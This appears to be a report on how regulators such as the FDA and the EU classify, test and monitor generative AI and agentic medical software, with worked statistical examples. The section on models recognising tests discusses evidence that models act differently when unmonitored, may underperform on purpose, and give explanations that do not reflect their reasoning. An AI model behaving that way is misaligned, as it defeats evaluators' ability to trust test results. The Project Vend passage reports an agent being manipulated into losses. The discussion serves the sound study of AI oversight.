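The consequences axis runs from limited to severe. Software that autonomously prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat poses less risk than software that autonomously starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. But software that only gives information can also pose a high risk. Innolitics reports that the FDA puts advice about hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash near the bottom of the axis, and advice about going to hospital with chest pain or adjusting background insulin near the top.

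The FDA would judge an output by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency sees a continuum between information and direction, and that a conversation can move along it. The man with diabetes might ask how insulin works, mention that his glucose is high, and three messages later be told how many units to take. Testing each answer separately could miss that change, so the FDA is considering how to assess realistic conversations as a whole.

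The FDA is also considering whether a function is riskier when patients use it, because they may be less able to recognise a mistake. The same could apply to tools that generalists use in place of specialists. For tools that decide when a patient needs urgent care, the agency considers both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals. A chatbot that sends everyone with a headache to the emergency department will rarely miss a stroke, but it will waste many patients' time and delay care for others.

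Lenz compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk. As oversight decreases, she argues, a wrong output becomes more likely to cause harm. This is true only if the error rate stays the same. An autonomous function that is wrong once in a million cases may be safer than a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten and has a tired doctor checking its answers. The activity axis measures only how easily a mistake could reach the patient. The FDA would use competency tests to examine how often the software makes mistakes.

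Covington's lawyers point out that the grid does not determine whether a function is a medical device, how much evidence each region would require, or how the regions correspond to device classes I to III. The FDA asks whether agents need additional evaluation and oversight but proposes no separate framework for them.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but says makers and reviewers need clear criteria for placing a device on them. The business federation is also concerned about sudden jumps in regulation. If a slight change in wording moved a product from "non-directive" to "action-directing" and greatly increased the cost of review, companies would design their products around that line. The federation wants the grid to guide evidence and risk management without becoming a new classification system.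 This would limit disruption for companies but leave the FDA with two rankings that could conflict.

### Scales for agents

Researchers who study agents have mostly started from control. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang define five levels by the role left to the user:

1. Operator: the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
2. Collaborator: the user and the agent share the planning and the work.
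3. Consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for expertise or preferences.
4. Approver: the agent involves the user only at risky or pre-specified points.
5. Observer: the user can watch the agent and stop it, but has no other part in the work.

Feng and his colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. A hospital could run the same model at level 2 on one ward and at level 5 on another.

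*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, describes an agent by four properties instead of a single level: its autonomy, its efficacy (how much it can change its surroundings), the complexity of its goals and the generality of its abilities. A driverless taxi is highly autonomous and can do a lot of physical damage, but it does only one job. A chatbot without tools can discuss almost anything but cannot directly change anything outside the conversation.

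*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European think tank Interface, also uses five levels but bases each on several properties: how broad the agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and which tools and environments it can reach. The proposal draws on British law for automated vehicles, and responsibility shifts from the user towards the developer as the level rises. A single level is convenient for a court, but an agent can rate high on one property and low on another. For example, an agent that only reorders hospital supplies, without any supervision, has a narrow task but a high degree of control over when and how it acts.

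None of the three schemes directly measures harm. An unsupervised agent would be at level 5 of Feng's scale whether it sorted holiday photos or ordered medical tests. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy dimension comes closest because it concerns effects on the world, but a large effect isn't necessarily harmful.

### Where the rankings differ

No regulator has ruled on the three deployments, but the definitions support the placements below. The app works from a doctor's plan, and the hospital agent orders new tests without approval when a potassium result is abnormal. The chat service appears on the FDA grid only for comparison, because device law does not currently cover it.

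| Deployment | SaMD matrix | FDA grid | Feng's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat service, asked for an insulin dose | No category | Action-directing information, severe consequences | Level 1 |
| Insulin app | Category II | Action-directing information, severe consequences | Between levels 1 and 3 |
| Hospital agent | Category II or III | Fully autonomous action, limited to severe consequences | Level 5 |

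The chat service's ranking changes the most between schemes. It is at the bottom of the agent scale because it acts only when the user asks, and it has no SaMD category because its maker declares no medical purpose. Yet on the FDA grid its advice would be as consequential as the app's. If the maker declared insulin dosing as a purpose, the SaMD matrix would put the service in category III, above the app, because the man uses it without a specialist's support.

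The app is hard to place on Feng's scale. The patient gives every injection, which makes him look like an operator, but the software chooses the dose and consults him only for his readings. A scale based on the user's role works best when the user understands the task well enough to direct it, and this patient may have no way to tell whether he should refuse an injection, even though he can.

For the hospital agent, the SaMD category depends on whether abnormal potassium counts as serious or critical, since a very high level can stop the heart. The agent's position on the FDA grid depends on the error considered, because a needless blood test has limited consequences while failing to follow up a dangerous result has severe ones. The grid also cannot be used to compare a needless test order with bad insulin advice, because the order ranks higher for independence and the advice for consequences.

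Suppose the hospital then requires a doctor to approve every test. The agent drops to level 4 on Feng's scale and to supervised action on the FDA grid, but its SaMD category stays the same because IMDRF's matrix does not account for the added supervision. A regulator that used only an autonomy scale, however, would rank the chat service last, even though its advice could put the man in hospital. Regulators can better judge how much evidence a maker should provide by considering potential harm, and how much supervision a system needs by considering its autonomy.

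### Do agents defeat risk assessment?

Every scheme that regulates AI according to harm assumes that somebody can describe what might go wrong. In *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation* (2026), Federico Faroldi argues that this assumption fails for agents. He says that risk assessment under the AI Act needs a stable purpose, a bounded set of foreseeable misuses, and a workable estimate of how likely and severe the harms are. Faroldi directs a research centre at the University of Pavia and took part in the working group for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI.

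A general agent's purpose is to do whatever the user needs. That is too broad to identify any particular risk, but a purpose narrow enough to do so would misdescribe the product. Faroldi contrasts an agent with a coffee machine, which people can misuse in only a few ways. An agent can combine permitted actions into sequences its developer never considered, and can discover new combinations itself.

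Faroldi objects to estimating harm because an agent changes the situation in which the harm occurs. When the hospital agent messages a patient, the patient may skip a dose, call an ambulance or ignore the next message. The likelihood and severity of later harm then depend partly on what the agent has already done. Faroldi considers these failures conceptual and says more data or more careful testing would not resolve them.

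He finds the same weakness in the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The code of practice lists dangers such as loss of human control, but one of its remedies, filtering inputs and outputs, does not catch a harmful sequence of actions.

Device regulators, however, already work without one of Faroldi's three requirements, a reliable probability of failure. Because there is no agreed method for estimating how often software will fail, IMDRF advises makers to assume that it will. They can still ask what the failure would do and who would notice. This works less well for an agent, whose "failure" could be any of many sequences of actions, but lacking that probability does not by itself make product regulation impossible.

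### A measure for agents in limited settings

Faroldi thinks regulators can still measure the risk of an agent confined to a limited environment. They would score the agent and its environment together, since the same agent may be safe in one setting and dangerous in another. One option is to measure how far the agent's performance falls short of the ideal, but the evaluator must then know what the ideal agent would do. The other is to set constraints, estimate the probability that the agent breaks each one during a task, and add up the results. The second option is often easier. For example, a hospital can prohibit the agent from messaging the wrong patient even if the hospital doesn't know the best way to handle every case.

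The sum can also include a weight for how serious each violation is. If *p* is the probability of breaking a rule during a task and *w* is its weight, the risk is

*R* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Suppose a hospital tests its potassium agent on 10,000 simulated cases, with these invented results:

| Rule broken | Cases | Weight | Contribution to *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders a test outside the approved list | 40 | 1 | 0.004 |
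| Messages a patient before a clinician has seen the result | 20 | 5 | 0.010 |
| Fails to alert a clinician to dangerously high potassium | 2 | 100 | 0.020 |
| Total | 62 | | 0.034 |

The rarest violation contributes more than half of the total. If the hospital makes it technically impossible to send a message before a clinician has seen the result, the score falls to 0.024. The hospital could compare safeguards this way, or a regulator could set a maximum score.

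The calculation also shows how unreliable such a score can be. With only two missed alerts, the true rate of missed alerts could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 in 10,000. Even if the other two rates were exact, the total could be as low as 0.016 or as high as 0.086. The score also depends on weights that someone has to choose. A hospital that gave a missed alert a weight of 20 instead of 100 would reduce the score by almost half without making the agent any safer.

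The setting must also be limited because the test cases have to resemble the agent's real work. The hospital knows roughly which patients and results the potassium agent will encounter, and it can give the agent a fixed set of tools. Nobody knows what mix of tasks a general agent with a browser, an email account and a credit card will face, so nobody can estimate how often it will break a rule, even if the rule is easy to write. "Do not deceive anyone" applies almost everywhere, but the rate of deception measured in appointment scheduling is a poor predictor of what the agent would do when negotiating a contract.

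For general agents, Faroldi therefore turns to duties addressed to the agent itself. He thinks a sufficiently capable system could recognise these duties as reasons for action.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Governments can regulate products with open-ended purposes and countless possible misuses, as they already do with laptops, kitchen knives and vans. A van can carry furniture, stolen goods or a bomb. Regulators check its brakes, lights and emissions, which matter on every journey, without having to list the journeys. They leave the choice of journey to the driver, who needs a licence and is responsible for what he does.

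The AI Act doesn't require a complete list either. Providers must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a provider can foresee, without predicting the steps, that an agent with an email account might send confidential data to the wrong person. Faroldi's first recommendation is also hard to reconcile with his claim that the failures are conceptual. He asks the EU's AI Office to commission a study of whether the Act's risk-management duties can work for agents already on the market, and of where they remain valid. If they remain valid in some cases, whether they work must depend at least partly on the agent and its setting.

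His argument is stronger on the question of who chooses the next step. A van's driver does this and can be regulated separately, whereas much of an agent's choice happens inside the product. Inspecting the agent's "brakes" would still be useful, for example to check that it stops on command, stays within its permissions and keeps accurate records. But passing that inspection would not show that the agent makes good decisions, just as a van's inspection does not show that its driver does.

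The case against product regulation therefore depends less on whether a system is an agent than on how much it can choose to do. A hospital agent with access only to potassium results, ten approved tests and one alert channel is limited enough to assess as a product. If the hospital later gives it a browser and lets it email anyone, the old score no longer applies.

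## Testing before release

After a regulator has decided how strictly to treat a system, the maker has to show that the system works. Makers of medical software usually do this by running one fixed version on a sample of cases and counting the errors. This method works well for an eye scanner, less well for a chatbot and worst for an agent.

### How makers test a conventional device

To test software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, for example, the maker collects photographs that it did not use in development, from patients like those the product is for. It asks eye specialists which photographs show disease, then runs the finished version on the same photographs and compares the software's answers with the specialists'.

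Suppose that 300 of 900 eye photographs show disease and the software flags 270 of them. Its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it catches, is 90 per cent. If it also flags 30 of the 600 healthy eyes, its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears, is 95 per cent. A sample of this size puts the true sensitivity between about 86 and 93 per cent. In a 510(k) application, the maker can compare these figures with those of the predicate.

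A test on nine hundred photographs can indicate how the software will perform on millions of later ones because the later ones will look much the same, the software gives the same answer to the same photograph, and specialists mostly agree on the right answer. The result is still only a starting point. Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* reports that makers test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks and that, in the FDA's view, such tests are not designed to predict how devices will behave in changing real-world conditions.

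Open-ended conversation undermines all three assumptions. Even if a patient could say only 20 meaningfully different things at each turn, a ten-turn conversation could take about 10 trillion forms. To draw a representative sample, a tester would have to know how often patients will say each thing, which nobody knows before release. The device's answers also vary, and two good doctors might disagree about which of them is right. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA as saying that the range of inputs and outputs for generative AI may be too large for testing on a representative sample to be practical.

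Public benchmarks, standard sets of questions that anyone can run, are an inexpensive substitute, but they have problems. A model's training data may include the questions, in which case a high score partly measures memory. According to the FDA's summary of a meeting on generative AI devices, Dr Badano said that benchmarking allows comparison on a large scale but warned that it risks overfitting, which means becoming good at the test instead of the task. Benchmarks also may not resemble real patients, and they stop being useful for comparison once most models score near the top, according to Innolitics's account of the agency's discussion paper.

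### Accuracy, consistency and robustness in EU law

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. The Article mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this, but does not specify a minimum score.

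Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these concepts suit image recognition and credit scoring much better than they suit agents. Accuracy needs a standard by which an output is right or wrong. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and no single allocation is correct. Consistency doesn't help, because in practice evaluators measure it as variation in accuracy or robustness over time, so an agent that made the same poor allocation every week would count as consistent.

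They consider robustness the best fit, since it concerns stable behaviour under changing conditions and doesn't depend on there being a right answer. But they object that the Act treats it mainly as protection against technical faults. They cite adaptive pricing software at German petrol stations, which researchers found had colluded to raise margins at customers' expense. A backup system would not have prevented this, because nothing had malfunctioned.

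The criticism of accuracy goes too far for many agents. The hospital's potassium agent either alerts a clinician to a dangerous result or fails to, so the provider could declare the share of such results that reach a clinician within an hour. The wording of Article 15 allows such a metric. However, there is no agreement on which metrics to use, since the only harmonised standard published by October 2026 concerned quality management.

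Article 9 requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life, which covers some of what Article 15 leaves out. But it applies only to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that it does not adequately address harm from interactions the provider did not foresee. They also note that deployers' only performance duties are monitoring and keeping logs, even though deployers decide which tools and permissions an agent gets.

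### The FDA's competency assessment

Medical schools cannot test a student on every possible patient, so examiners sample the student's knowledge and judgement and then watch the student at work. The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026, which is not guidance, considers a similar approach for generative AI. Makers would first benchmark the finished device outside the clinic and then confirm its performance under clinical conditions. Devices that rank higher on the risk grid would need more evidence.

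Innolitics lists ten elements of benchmarking, from which a maker would choose according to the device's intended use and risk:

| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Escalates in time, without false reassurance or needless alarm |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resists manipulation and gradual drift, but still answers proper questions |
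| Safety | Handling uncertainty | Admits doubt and defers to a clinician where evidence is disputed or old |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Follows current guidelines and knows which drugs conflict |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Asks follow-up questions and doesn't settle on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, converts units, spots impossible values |
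| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Suits the patient's level of understanding and doesn't pressure the patient |
| Generalisability | Reliability | Gives stable answers when testers repeat, reword or reorder a question |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Works for different populations, accents and levels of literacy |
| Agents | Agentic competence | Plans safely, notices tool errors, stops for approval before irreversible steps |

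DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) divides the paper differently from some other summaries, listing five dimensions of competence: clinical knowledge, analytic capabilities, safety behaviours, communication and generalisability. These largely overlap with the first nine elements but omit the element for agents.

For the hospital agent, that last element is the most important. A tester could make the laboratory system return last week's potassium result under today's date and see whether the agent notices that it is identical to the old one. Another test could give the agent an urgent reason to cancel a patient's treatment and check whether it still waits for a doctor. An agent could fail both tests even if it answers every medical question correctly.

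Innolitics reports that the FDA would expect makers to set their methods and pass criteria in advance and to use graders who are independent of both the maker and the model's developer. A language model could grade the answers, but the FDA would expect it to be independent too. Innolitics, which sells testing and regulatory services to device makers, welcomes automated grading because experts could grade a small share of the answers and check the automated grader against the experts' grades.

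DHInsights explains that where there is no single right answer, the FDA might compare the device with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". For a tool that assists a doctor, the FDA might test the doctor and the tool together. Matching the median clinician is a sensible minimum, but a model with the same average error rate as doctors could still do much more harm to one group of patients, because every copy of the model can make the same mistake with the same kind of patient, while different doctors make different mistakes.

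Good benchmark results might not be enough. Innolitics and Lenz list the same five forms of clinical confirmation:

1. Retrospective evaluation: the device works through records of real patients whose treatment is over.
2. Shadow deployment: the device runs in a clinic on current cases, but staff and patients don't see its output.
3. Standardised patients: trained actors play patients and talk to the device.
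4. Clinician adjudication: clinicians judge the device's output on real cases.
5. Prospective study: patients use the device under a research plan, sometimes with random assignment to the device or to ordinary care.

The paper would not require a prospective study for every device. The cheaper methods suit the insulin app, because a doctor can compare its recommended dose with the treatment plan before anyone injects it. They reveal less about an agent. In shadow deployment, the hospital agent could decide to message a patient, but the patient would never receive the message. The test would show the agent's first decision but little of what could follow, such as the patient panicking, skipping a dose or writing back.

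Lenz considers all five methods reasonable and finds precedents for them in other devices. She objects that the paper addresses how to measure performance before explaining how makers should set the design requirements that would determine a pass mark. Without those requirements, a maker could run every benchmark in the table and still not know what score is good enough.

### The public comments

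RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments. According to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, they came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports rigorous testing but objects to calling the result "competency", a word it says implies human-like or general ability. It wants makers to show how a device performs on defined tasks, such as gathering a patient's history or recognising when a case needs a doctor, and to say where it is unreliable. It also asks the FDA for examples of when shadow deployment would provide enough evidence. Innolitics, by contrast, likes the division into separate competencies and would welcome a common examination, because reviewers could then compare scores across products.

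In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that healthcare provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. A hospital that buys an agent usually can't examine the model inside it. But it knows its patients and computer systems better than the maker does, so some testing would have to take place there whoever is responsible.

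Others dispute whether the FDA needs a new approach or has the power to adopt one. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that after the agency's November 2024 meeting on generative AI, the device industry group AdvaMed argued that existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated pathways. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts now question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

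The Chamber's dispute with the FDA is partly about words, because makers would choose the ten elements to fit a device's intended use anyway. But it also concerns how much an examiner can infer from a good score. A medical student who can manage a complicated case of kidney failure can almost certainly read a clock and add up a column of doses, so examiners don't check. The same inference is unsafe for a language model, which can do very well on one task and badly on a similar one. This unevenness, which researchers call "jaggedness", is a reason to test each task separately, as the Chamber wants. But a list of tasks has gaps. A patient reporting glucose readings may mention chest pain, for example. Makers would therefore need the broader safety tests as well as the task tests, to cover work they don't expect.

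### Testing whole trajectories

The hospital agent could store a potassium result, retrieve it correctly two days later, and act on it after a newer result has arrived. The patient would then receive the wrong advice even though every component had worked.

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) identifies five assumptions of simple software testing that agents break. Repeating a test may not repeat the result. A system may fail even when each of its components works. Instructions such as "escalate appropriately" are too vague to turn into exact requirements. Outside services, data and people change in ways that a test environment doesn't copy. An agent's behaviour can also drift with its memory and surroundings, so evidence from before release goes out of date. The paper concludes that testers should judge complete trajectories in realistic settings, while keeping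 the ordinary component tests.

There is little research on the last problem, whether a system remains valid over time. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues reviewed, only 14 dealt mainly with it, compared with 105 that dealt mainly with behaviour. These counts don't measure the quality of the work.

A simple calculation shows why success on single steps can mislead. If an agent completes each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, and errors on different steps are independent, the chance that it completes 50 steps without an error is

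0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

About four tasks in ten would contain at least one error. To complete 99 per cent of such tasks without error, the agent could make only about one error in every 5,000 steps.

Errors are rarely independent in practice, so the reliability of each step doesn't determine how often an agent completes whole tasks. An agent that gets 99 per cent of steps right could complete 99 per cent of its 50-step tasks if its errors all fell in the same few confusing tasks, but only 50 per cent if no two errors fell in the same task. Agents can also notice and repair mistakes. If errors were independent, an agent that repaired half of them before they did any harm would complete about 78 per cent of these tasks. Testers can learn which of these cases applies only by testing whole tasks.

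Rare failures raise another difficulty, the number of tests. Suppose the hospital wants to show that its agent misses a dangerous result in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs would be 0.9999ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, that chance has to fall to 5 per cent:

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

The hospital needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. One failure would raise the requirement to about 47,400 runs. Ten thousand clean runs, the number of simulated cases in the earlier example, would show only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

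A computer can easily produce 30,000 simulated runs, but grading them is harder. Clinicians who spent ten minutes on each run would need 5,000 hours, about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. An automated grader would be much faster, but if it caught only half the failures, 30,000 apparently clean runs would support an upper limit on the failure rate no lower than 2 in 10,000. The simulated patients also have to resemble real ones. More runs make the estimate more precise for the cases in the simulation, but they don't correct for the kinds of patient its designers forgot.

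### Project Vend

Anthropic's vending machine experiments, called Project Vend, are a small example of how performance can vary between settings. In the first, an office trial, Claude sold metal cubes below cost. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that over about a month the model found suppliers for speciality drinks and adjusted its stock to what employees wanted. But it also gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, didn't recognise when they were exploiting its prices, and lost money.

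Anthropic repeated the experiment some months later with better models, better oversight tools and a second AI agent as "CEO". Results improved substantially in Anthropic's own offices. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, however, the same system gave away a PlayStation 5, ordered live fish and lost more than $1,000, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. The headline of the newspaper's article put the loss at hundreds of dollars.

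Anthropic used models from 2025, and current ones might well run the shop better. Comparing the two sites is also a poor experiment, because the customers differed as well as the building. But a premarket test has to predict how an agent will behave in a new place with different customers. A regulator who had watched the second version in Anthropic's offices would have seen good results and had little reason to expect it to give away games consoles at the other site. Customers are part of an agent's environment, and some of them will try to talk it into a bargain. A test with cooperative users would miss this, as would a test of whether the agent can calculate a profit margin.

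### When a model recognises the test

All of these methods assume that a system behaves in the test as it would in use, an assumption that is becoming harder to defend. Gardhouse and colleagues point to research suggesting that agents can appear to follow instructions when they expect monitoring and act differently when they don't, citing *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by Joe Needham and coauthors. Gardhouse and colleagues also report that a model's explanations do not necessarily reflect the reasoning that shapes its behaviour, so asking a model whether it noticed the test may not settle the question.

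A model that recognises a test might behave equally well when it is not being tested, but good test results alone can no longer establish this. If a model recognised the test in 60 per cent of 30,000 clean runs and was careful only in those, the remaining 12,000 runs would be the only useful evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and they would support a failure rate below about 2.5 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If it recognised every test, even a million clean runs would provide no evidence about how it behaves when it believes nobody is checking.

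A model's ability to recognise a test affects some results more than others. A good score on calculating insulin doses still demonstrates ability, because knowing that it is being tested doesn't help a model calculate correctly. A poor score is less informative, since the model could be holding back on purpose. Tests of conduct are the most affected, because whether an agent stays within its permissions, admits a mistake or waits for approval depends on what it chooses to do, and it could choose differently if it recognises the test.

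Product regulators faced this problem in 2015, when US authorities revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. Testing cars on the road made this cheating harder. The AI equivalent is to make tests look like ordinary work, for example by using real records in shadow deployment. But investigators could find the code that Volkswagen's engineers had deliberately written. A model, however, may learn to distinguish tests from real work without anyone intending it, and no line of code would reveal this.

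The agent approach has the same problem. An examination for an AI "doctor" is as easy to recognise as a device benchmark, and supervised practice may be easier still because the supervision is obvious. Technical limits are less vulnerable. If the hospital's computer system blocks a message until a clinician has seen the result, the block works whether or not the agent treats the situation as a test.

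## Updates and monitoring after release

Testing before release examines one version of a system. The maker of the insulin app may want to release a better version within months, and its model supplier may change the model even sooner. Product law therefore needs a way to decide when a changed product still counts as the one the regulator examined.

### Why a change needs permission

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a medical device at one point in time. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that this system assumes the device will stay largely the same while people use it. The maker of a device with 510(k) clearance needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change in intended use. The rule is stricter for class III devices with premarket approval, where any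 change that affects safety or effectiveness generally requires a supplement to the original application. Makers can introduce smaller changes themselves if they document them properly.

Requiring a new application for every update works for a pacemaker, whose design may not change for years. But a company that retrains its software every three months could have to file four applications a year, and it might leave a known weakness in place to avoid the paperwork.

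The FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in 2019 to solve this problem, and Congress gave it a firm legal basis in December 2022. Under section 515C of the device statute (*§ 360e–4* in the U.S. Code), a maker needs no new application for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has already approved or cleared. The device must be safe and effective even without the planned changes, so a company can't sell a weak product on the promise of fixing it later. A cleared device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may require the plan to include performance requirements, labelling, and notification if the device does not work as intended.

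Congress also required that a competitor using a device with a plan as its predicate use the version that the FDA reviewed, not one that the maker later changed under the plan. Otherwise, the FDA could clear new devices by comparing them with software that no reviewer had examined.

### What a plan contains

The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the three-part structure of the December 2024 version:

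- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. It also states how often changes will happen, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every copy of the device will change in the same way.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. The maker fixes the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data.
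- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

Two updates that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose one update lets an insulin-dosing app accept readings from a new sensor, and another removes a question that patients found annoying. If the app relied on that question to catch faulty readings, the new sensor's errors could reach the dose calculation.

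The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. They may improve performance, extend the device to new sources of data, or adapt it to a particular group within the patients it already serves. The changes must stay within the device's intended use and, with few exceptions, within its formal indications. The agency's hypothetical examples show where it would draw the line:

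| Device | Change a plan could cover | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care monitor | Fewer false alarms without a meaningful loss of sensitivity | Predicting that a patient will become unstable |
| Skin lesion software | Use on more smartphones with good enough cameras | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or directly by patients |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Detecting more misplaced tubes | Detecting a collapsed lung |

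The FDA will also consider plans for software that updates itself, and suggests that makers set boundaries for such updates. Changing the plan will usually require a new application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, stress that companies must implement changes exactly as the plan prescribes.

### When a change fails its test

If an update misses its pass mark and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker must record the failure and keep the update out of the device. But *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) notes that the maker may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. A corrupted data file would be a good reason to repeat a test, but a disappointing score would not, because repeated testing makes a lucky pass more likely. If an inadequate model has a 5 per cent chance of passing one test, it has about a 14 per cent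 chance of passing at least one of three independent tests.

To release an update without a new application, the maker has to follow the agreed method, however good the result. In one of the FDA's examples, a company follows its plan in retraining software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new application. Releasing the update without one would generally make the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA could seek to seize it or obtain an injunction.

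Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring, is one example of a product updated under a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports that the retrained version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The new version also had to perform no worse than the old one in subgroups of patients before it went into use. Product regulation works as intended here because Fibresolve still has the same job after the update.

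### Replacing the model in the insulin app

Suppose the maker of the insulin app wants to replace the frontier model inside it with a newer one, and the FDA has authorised a plan that covers the replacement. The plan defines a dangerous error as advice that departs from the doctor's instructions enough to cause serious harm, and requires the rate of such errors to be below 3 per cent. The maker expects the new model's rate to be 2 per cent. These figures are invented, and a real insulin product would probably need a much lower limit.

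The maker chooses a one-sided 5 per cent test with 80 per cent power. A model with a true error rate of 3 per cent would then have only a 5 per cent chance of passing, while a model with the expected rate of 2 per cent would have an 80 per cent chance. The number of independent test cases is approximately

*n* = [1.645√(0.03 × 0.97) + 0.842√(0.02 × 0.98)]² ÷ (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,590

The new model passes if it makes no more than 36 dangerous errors in the 1,590 cases. Forty errors would be a rate of 2.5 per cent, below the limit, but the model would still fail because a model with a true rate of 3 per cent could easily make that few by chance.

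The number of cases needed depends on the margin between the expected error rate and the limit. A maker that expected an error rate of 1 per cent would need only about 330 cases, but at 2.5 per cent it would need about 6,800. A stricter limit also increases the number. With a limit of 0.3 per cent and an expected rate of 0.2 per cent, the test would need about 16,300 cases.

A pass is good evidence that the overall rate of dangerous errors is below 3 per cent for patients and questions like those in the test, but the app could still be unsafe for some groups. Suppose 159 of the cases involve patients with kidney disease, and the model makes 16 dangerous errors with them and 20 with everyone else. It passes with exactly 36 errors, although its error rate is 10 per cent for patients with kidney disease and 1.4 per cent for the rest.

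The new model could also pass and still be worse than the old one. If the old model made dangerous errors in 1 per cent of cases and the new one made them in 2 per cent, the error rate would double but stay under the limit. The FDA therefore recommends comparing each update with both the original device and the most recent version.

The test is least informative about new abilities. The old model might have been unable to read a photograph of a meal, so the test cases contain no photographs. If the new model can estimate carbohydrates from a picture, patients may start sending pictures, and the 1,590 cases can't be used to measure how often the resulting doses are dangerous. More cases of the same kind would make the error rate for the old tasks more precise but would provide no information about the new one.

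Similarly, in the FDA's intensive care example, the maker retrains a monitor to improve its sensitivity and discovers that it can now predict instability before it begins. The maker needs a new application before it can offer the prediction, and until then it can leave the feature out. A conversational model's new abilities are harder to leave out, because patients may find them by asking. The maker can block photographs if it knows that the new model can interpret them, but some new abilities are less obvious. For example, a more persuasive model might talk a hesitant patient into a dose that the patient was right to question.

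A maker that plans to replace a model therefore needs to look for new behaviour as well as set a pass mark for old tasks. The search could include the broader safety tests that the FDA is considering for first release, but the maker can't set a pass mark for an ability that nobody has thought of. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* interprets the FDA's guidance as excluding "unrestricted model replacement", so the agency would probably expect the maker to limit what the new model may do in the app.

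### Few makers use the plans

In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) looked for these plans among 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 devices (5.4 per cent) had one, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

Public information about these plans is incomplete. About 90 per cent of them came with a public list of modifications. For the remaining devices, roughly four, outsiders can't tell which changes the FDA has authorised. About 83 per cent of the plans came with a public protocol, and only 72 per cent reported all the elements that the researchers looked for. The public lists can vary considerably. Fibresolve's plan covered retraining, while UpDoc's covers new insulin products and ways of entering data but lists no change to a conversational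 model.

Among devices with a plan for notifying users, 70 per cent relied on changes to the label or instructions, and 30 per cent on direct correspondence. Patients who have used an app for a year are unlikely to reread its instructions, so a label change may be a poor way to tell them that the app now behaves differently.

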